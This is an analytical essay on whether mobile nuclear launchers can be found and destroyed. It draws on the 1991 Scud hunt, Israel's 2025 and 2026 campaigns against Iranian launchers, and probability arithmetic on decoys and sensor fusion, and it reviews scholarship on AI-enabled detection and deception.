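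Ross finds the research careful and well documented, but predicts that defenders of the older view will object to how often Long and Green write "likely", "could have" and "suggestive" when they describe what the United States could do. Such hedging is hard to avoid while so many records are secret. Lieber and Press likewise say that nobody can yet establish how long American superiority at sea lasted. More documents have since come out, and *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, praises a later book by Green for its extensive use of declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. That book is about why the superpowers kept competing when neither could expect to win a nuclear war, so it is more useful for understanding American aims than for estimating how many launchers the United States could follow.

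The evidence is firmer at sea than on land. A fleet commander said his forces knew where the Soviet submarines were, several histories support him, and the Soviet Union changed how it used them at great expense. The land programmes Ross lists show that the United States worked hard on the problem, but a country can spend heavily on a search and still find little, as the United States did in Iraq in 1991.

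### How much has changed

Bracken's claim that there was almost no way to hit moving targets during the Cold War is too broad. Long and Green report important successes against such targets, and Bracken himself describes American tracking of Soviet submarines.

The claim is more plausible if he means only trucks. An attack submarine trailing a missile submarine carries its own weapons and can fire within minutes. When a satellite finds a launcher deep inside the Soviet Union, a weapon still has to travel there, and the launcher can leave before the weapon arrives. The United States might therefore have collected excellent intelligence on Soviet launchers and still been unable to destroy many of them.

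If Long and Green are right about land as well as sea, the transparency revolution is a change of degree. Searching is faster and may be cheaper, and more countries may be able to do it. To track Soviet submarines, the United States needed a worldwide listening network and a large fleet of attack submarines, which hardly any other country could afford. Bracken's method relies largely on commercial technology. An Indian search for Pakistani launchers would be a new danger even if the United States had already used every technique involved.

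Their history also suggests that vulnerable weapons do not make war inevitable. But the Soviet Union had many missiles on land while the United States was trailing its submarines, so this is weak evidence about a country with only a few launchers. Ludvik offers a closer comparison. He writes that stronger powers have several times considered destroying a small rival's nuclear weapons, but none of the crises he examined ended in a disarming strike. He mainly credits the weaker country's conventional forces, along with alliances, norms and geography. Better sensors would not remove any of these obstacles, though they might make a leader more willing to risk a strike.

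### Stronger counterforce, no cuts and no build-up

Bracken wants governments to discuss restraint, while Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its ability to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they argue that a leader who is losing a conventional war to the United States can expect prison or death, and may use a nuclear weapon to force a halt. NATO planned to do much the same if it was losing to the Soviet Union. If the United States could destroy most of the leader's arsenal, he might choose exile instead, and if he attacked anyway, fewer of his weapons would reach their targets.

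Lieber and Press want nuclear as well as conventional weapons for this purpose. The largest American conventional bomb has the power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest nuclear weapon has the power of about 300 tons. Because the blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, the nuclear weapon can destroy targets about four times as far away, which helps against a launcher that has moved since it was last seen.

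Lieber and Press also warn against cutting nuclear arsenals. Cuts reduce the number of targets, while the conventional weapons, missile defences and submarine-hunting forces that threaten those targets keep improving. According to a one-line summary in the Belfer Center's *International Security* newsletter, they advise the United States to "enhance its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its nuclear forces". They are more cautious in the article itself, where they write that better counterforce could set off arms races and tempt countries to strike first, and that whether it is worth having depends on the case.

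They argue that American restraint would achieve little, because the United States will keep buying precise weapons and better sensors for conventional wars, and rivals will feel threatened by them. This argument is convincing about sensors, but it does not apply to new low-yield nuclear warheads, which have no conventional use and which the United States could choose not to build. Ross, by contrast, wants the United States to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in its strategy. He accepts much of Long and Green's history but fears that American nuclear superiority will drive major rivals into an arms race.

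Lieber and Press turned the 2017 article into a chapter of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). By 2023, when the Atlantic Council published their *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, China's expansion had led them to worry about a build-up as well as cuts. American policy is to aim nuclear weapons only at military targets, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities. Each new Chinese silo therefore adds a target that the United States would have to be able to hit after absorbing a first strike. Lieber and Press thought that this policy would push the United States to add one or two thousand warheads to its existing missiles and bombers, and that Russia and China would respond in kind.

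Lieber and Press propose to threaten enemy cities in retaliation for the most extreme attacks, while keeping and gradually improving counterforce for other cases, above all North Korea. A threat against cities might need only a hundred surviving warheads, and a total force of a thousand could perhaps guarantee that many. They argue that this would not endanger more civilians than the present policy, because many military targets are in cities and attacks on hardened sites would spread fallout widely. The proposal would remove one reason for a larger American arsenal. But Russia and China would still face improving American counterforce, so the proposal might slow their expansion less than Lieber and Press hope.

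No treaty has limited such a build-up since New START, the last cap on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball, in *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, warns that both countries could soon add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers for the first time in more than 35 years. President Trump has said he wants a better treaty, and Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, welcomes that goal. James Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces the growing dangers of escalation, arms racing and proliferation partly to the American practice of targeting opponents' nuclear forces. Lieber and Press would give up that practice as the response to an all-out Russian or Chinese attack but keep it against North Korea.

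## Launcher hunts in practice, and the case for the hider

The calculations so far have used assumed rates of detection and destruction. Some real results are available from wars in which the missiles carried conventional warheads. An American-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile launchers in 1991. Israel hunted Iran's in June 2025, and did so again with the United States in 2026.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq fired Scuds, inaccurate missiles of Soviet design, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Many early sorties targeted fixed launch sites and missile factories, which did little good because Iraq fired only from vehicles.

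After the Gulf War, Time magazine reported that American commanders had announced knocking out 16 mobile launchers. Nobody has confirmed that aircraft destroyed even one. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Pentagon's post-war study, said aircraft may have destroyed a few, but "nowhere near the numbers reported during the war". According to *Scud War, Round Three* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, UN inspectors found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any. The inspectors found mobile launchers that had survived, 19 by one count and ten by another.

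William Rosenau's 2001 RAND study, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, explains why so much flying achieved so little. Iraq dispersed its launchers before the bombing began and set out convincing decoys, some of them made in East Germany. The fixed sites that the coalition bombed on the first night were also decoys. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. A launcher looked almost exactly like any other truck on radar and infrared sensors. Pilots spotted launchers by eye on 42 occasions but could release a weapon on only eight.

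Decoys mainly cast doubt on the record of kills, because the Survey could not rule out that every "launcher" hit from the air was really a decoy, a truck or something else that looked similar. The delay between finding a launcher and striking it did at least as much as decoys to save the real ones. The Pentagon estimated that a launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, which left an arriving aircraft 78 square miles to search. Even when British special forces on the ground found targets, it took 50 minutes or more to get bombs onto them.

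Iraq fired 88 missiles, 33 of them in the first week. The daily rate then fell from 4.7 to 1.5, which defenders of the hunt attribute to pressure on Iraqi crews. Rosenau points out that the ground teams searched only western Iraq, yet after the first week Iraq fired from the west and the south at about the same rate. This is evidence that the ground teams did not cause the drop, but the aircraft could have, since they patrolled both areas. Firing also picked up again in the last week of the war, so whatever had slowed the crews was wearing off.

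### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel did much better, at least by its own account. It began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 and said three days later that it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, as Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025) reports. By 19 June it claimed to have destroyed between half and two-thirds, and Iran was still firing, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 19, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). Iran's salvos had shrunk from about 40 missiles to a handful.

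No outside body seems to have published its own count of the launchers lost. Israeli officers disagreed about the June losses. The Jerusalem Post writes that some senior sources put them at two-thirds of the force and others at around half. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, the estimates differ by about 60 launchers, more than many nuclear states would have in total.

Israel's success against Iran's missile launchers owed much to its control of the air. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Iran kept missiles in underground bases and planned to bring launchers out to fire. Because Iran had no working air defences above the exits, Israeli aircraft could hit the launchers as they emerged and close the tunnel entrances, trapping the missiles still inside. According to JNS's *Prior to US strikes on Iran, Israeli strikes dealt a severe blow*,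 Israeli strikes also pushed the launch crews eastward, and some crews abandoned their trucks.

The second campaign followed the same pattern. The Media Line's *80% of Iran's Air Defense Systems, 60% of Its Missile Launchers* reports the Israeli chief of staff's claim that Israel knocked out about 80 percent of Iran's air defences and over 60 percent of its launchers in the opening phase. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) gives a more detailed Israeli assessment, in which Israel had destroyed a third of about 500 launchers and disabled another third, leaving about 160. Iranian fire at Israel fell from around 100 missiles a day to four or five on some days.

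It isn't clear how these totals fit together, which would be a problem for a planner who had to find every launcher. The June 2025 claims imply a force of about 360, of which 120 to 180 survived, yet the 2026 estimate starts from 500. Iran may have built or repaired several hundred launchers in nine months. The larger figure also includes stationary launchers, and it may count some that Israel had already destroyed. It's also possible that one of the estimates was wrong.

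The only American estimate made public since then is of missiles, not launchers. In November 2026, US intelligence put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, with low confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Lior Ben Ari (2026) of the Israeli news site Ynet writes that this is at least half of Iran's prewar stock, and quotes an Israeli official warning that Iran is rearming. The estimate doesn't contradict the launcher claims, since a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat, but it is hard to reconcile with claims that Iran's missile force was destroyed.

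Bracken would expect better technology to explain Israel's success, but published accounts are too thin to show how much it contributed. Air control can't be the whole explanation, because the coalition also had it over Iraq. In 2026 Israeli aircraft could receive new targets in flight, an Israeli official says in Ynetnews' *IDF says destroyed 70% of Iran's missile launchers*, which is a large improvement on 50 minutes. But Iran also made the search easier by relying on tunnels with fixed entrances.

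### Why these were not tests of a disarming strike

A hunt for conventional missiles succeeds if it reduces the enemy's fire, for example from 100 missiles a day to five. If those five were nuclear, the result would be a catastrophe. Both hunts also took days or weeks, during which the enemy knew it was under attack and kept shooting. Israel took until the fourth day to claim it had destroyed a third of Iran's launchers. A nuclear-armed government would have had ample time to retaliate with the rest.

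Launchers in both wars also revealed their positions by firing. In Iraq the coalition could rarely find them before they fired and concentrated on catching them afterwards, which is too late if the missile is nuclear. Trapping missiles underground doesn't reliably prevent a launch either, because the owner can dig them out and fire them a week later. And Russia or China would not let enemy aircraft circle over its launchers for days.

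But some of the differences favour the attacker. A nuclear warhead can wreck a launcher whose location is known only roughly, which Israeli bombs could not do. A surprise attack might also catch most launchers in their bases, whereas Iraq had dispersed its own in advance. We can therefore learn a good deal from Iran and Iraq about conventional war against launchers, but rather little about a surprise first strike.

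### The arithmetic of finding all of them

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, a better rate than even Israel claimed, and suppose the outcomes are independent. On average 2.5 launchers survive. The chance that none does is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

There is also about a 10 percent chance that five or more survive.

Failures that share a cause change these odds. Say there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's method works as intended and destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability, and a 10 percent chance that the defender has a good countermeasure, which cuts the probability to 59 percent. The average is still 95 percent and the expected number of survivors is still 2.5, but the chance of a clean sweep becomes

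0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

The attacker is now more likely than not to destroy every launcher, but also runs a one-in-ten risk that about 20 survive. Whether the attack looks worth the risk depends on that 90 percent figure, which no peacetime test can establish.

Decoys work by using up the attacker's weapons. If the defender adds 150 perfect decoys to 50 launchers and the attacker can hit only 100 of the 200 targets, half the launchers escape attack and about 26 survive. If the attacker can hit all 200, the decoys save no launchers. Software that rejects 80 percent of the decoys would leave few enough targets for the attacker to hit them all. But if it also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the real launchers, five escape attack and about seven survive in all. Imperfect decoys can therefore still save launchers, because an attacker trying to screen them out may reject some real launchers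 too.

### Telling launchers from trucks

Suppose there are 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, and a detector catches 95 percent of the launchers while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the other vehicles. It produces 95 true alarms and 495 false ones (5 percent of 9,900), so only about one flagged vehicle in six is a launcher.

Bracken's remedy is to combine sources. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them, as the figures for equally good and independent sources show:

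| Rule for flagging a vehicle | Launchers found | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| One source | 95 | 495 |
| Two sources, both must agree | 90 | 25 |
| Three sources, any two must agree | 99 | 72 |

As in the earlier example, the two-source rule misses some real launchers. With a third source and a majority vote, the hunter misses fewer launchers than with one source and still removes most false alarms. This is a stronger argument for fusion than the one Bracken makes.

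Combining sources fails when they make the same mistakes. If 99 of the other vehicles are decoys or trucks that look like launchers to every sensor, they stay on the list however many sensors the hunter adds. If ten launchers are in tunnels that no sensor can see into, no voting rule will find them. The coalition had this problem in 1991, when launchers looked like ordinary trucks on both radar and infrared, so checking one against the other would have gained little. Phone traffic and satellite pictures are less likely to be wrong for the same reasons, and Bracken's case is strongest where the hunter has sources this different.

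### Wu Riqiang on doubt as a deterrent

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang doesn't think China hid its forces very well, but his work still supports the case for the hider. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". He concludes that China has a very low standard for effective deterrence. On this view, a hider doesn't have to be confident that its missiles would survive, as long as the attacker can't be confident of destroying them.

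The arithmetic gives this some support. If a president's forces have a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and failures are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one launcher survives. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) applies the same reasoning to tracking with AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani also asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

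Those who think hidden forces are in danger have a good reply. Nobody attacked China in the years Wu models, but nobody had a pressing reason to, so the peace is weak evidence that doubt prevented a war. A leader who believed that nuclear war was coming anyway would compare facing two or three surviving missiles with facing 50, and might strike. If Press is right about China's build-up, China is no longer content with uncertain retaliation. And the model's last case is 2010, before most of the technology Bracken describes.

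China chose to accept some of its vulnerability. The abstract of Wu's Belfer Center seminar on the subject, *Merits of Uncertainty*, describes a nuclear philosophy that puts political control ahead of survivability. China could therefore make its missiles safer from attack by loosening control over them, for instance by keeping warheads on more launchers, though this would increase the risk of an accident or unauthorised launch.

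Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests another way doubt can be dangerous. He thinks that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. This is a plausible conjecture, which he presents as how things look at an early stage. If he is right, doubt about retaliation might restrain the attacker but make the hider more reckless.

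### Edward Geist on AI that deceives

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a more direct case for the hider in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI will help states deceive as well as detect. In a review for *Insight Turkey*, Karadeniz (2025) explains that Geist's "fog-of-war machines" are deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Geist also thinks total awareness is impossible in principle, because the hunter must always reason from uncertain evidence, which the hider can tamper with.

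The example of 100 launchers shows why tampering is attractive. Suppose the defender does nothing to hide its launchers, and the detector still catches 95 percent of them, but the defender makes 20 percent of other vehicles trigger an alarm instead of 5 percent. False alarms rise from 495 to 1,980, and the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers falls from one in six to less than one in 20.

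A finder would answer that this defender corrupted the hunter's only source. If the hunter has three independent sources and the defender corrupts one of them in the same way, false alarms under a majority vote rise from 72 to about 213, which hinders the hunt but doesn't defeat it. To do serious harm, the defender needs fakes that agree across several sources, so a false launcher may need a false convoy and false radio traffic. The defender also can never be sure that its fakes are working, as Bracken warns.

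Deception doesn't help a launcher that is still in its base, either. Pimpale makes this point most forcefully in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, calling Russian and Chinese launchers in garrison "sitting targets" for an attack without warning. Russia's patrols are an exception, but the vulnerability of launchers in garrison is the real weakness of the hider's position. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could find most dispersed launchers as well, though he accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

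Iraq's use of decoys in 1991 supports Geist's general claim, since cheap decoys fooled even the US Air Force. But no public trial has tested his claim about AI by setting AI-made deception against a modern system for finding launchers, so nobody knows which would improve faster.

### Other work from 2025 and 2026

The same lack of trials limits most recent writing on AI and second-strike forces. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with 32 experts in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They conclude that secrecy "cannot deliver the same nuclear survivability benefits it did in the past". They worry most about the data trail that soldiers and staff leave through phones, apps and purchases, which closely matches Bracken's touchpoints.

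Their best example is a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers. The Russian government said the soldiers had given away their position by using mobile phones. This is evidence that phones can expose troops, although the government had a motive to blame the dead. But these soldiers were gathered in one place, and a missile crew that moves every few hours is a harder target.

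Shaw and colleagues also describe Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025 on five Russian airbases, which reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack shows that a country can damage nuclear forces with conventional weapons when it knows where those forces are. But Ukraine launched the drones from civilian trucks parked near the bases, and Russia failed to notice those trucks on its own territory. The attack therefore supports the case for hiding weapons in trucks at least as much as the case for finding them.

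Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between detection and concealment, but they study a secret programme to build a first bomb, not mobile missiles. They score both capabilities on an invented scale, with detection starting at 50 and concealment at 20. Concealment then grows smoothly with commercial AI, while detection improves in occasional steps because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis.

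Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average, or half an attempt per decade. With slow AI progress, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.17, so about a third of attempts escape detection. With the fastest progress it is 0.40, or four-fifths of attempts. A large early investment in detection brings the slow-progress figure close to zero but lowers the fast-progress figure only to 0.39, largely because concealment can reach 120 on their scale while even improved detection stops at 82. They say they are not trying to predict anything.

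Their model shouldn't be applied to launchers. In the model, commercial AI helps the concealer, mainly by replacing expertise that a secret bomb programme would otherwise need, whereas Bracken expects commercial technology to help the hunter. Both could be right, because launchers, unlike small weapons laboratories, have to drive on roads where sensors can see them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out their argument about launchers in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and go through it at length in the 80,000 Hours interview. They acknowledge that AI is suited to finding launchers, because the task means recognising patterns in large amounts of data, and that states can train software on the many pictures of launchers in parades. The software wouldn't have to pinpoint each vehicle. If it narrowed the area where a launcher might be, an attacker could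 cover that area with far fewer warheads.

They still favour the hider, mostly because the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. By the search-area formula, doubling a launcher's speed can quadruple the ground an attacker has to cover. In a crisis the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage, though this would be very provocative. None of these steps requires AI as good as the attacker's.

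This part of their case rests on reasoned judgment, since nobody has tried these measures against a modern search. It also assumes that the defender has time to respond, and Lalwani says that a very fast advance in AI "could really change the calculus". The defender must first realise that its launchers have become detectable, which took the Soviet Union years with its submarines. It can then put up nets in weeks, but tunnels take longer.
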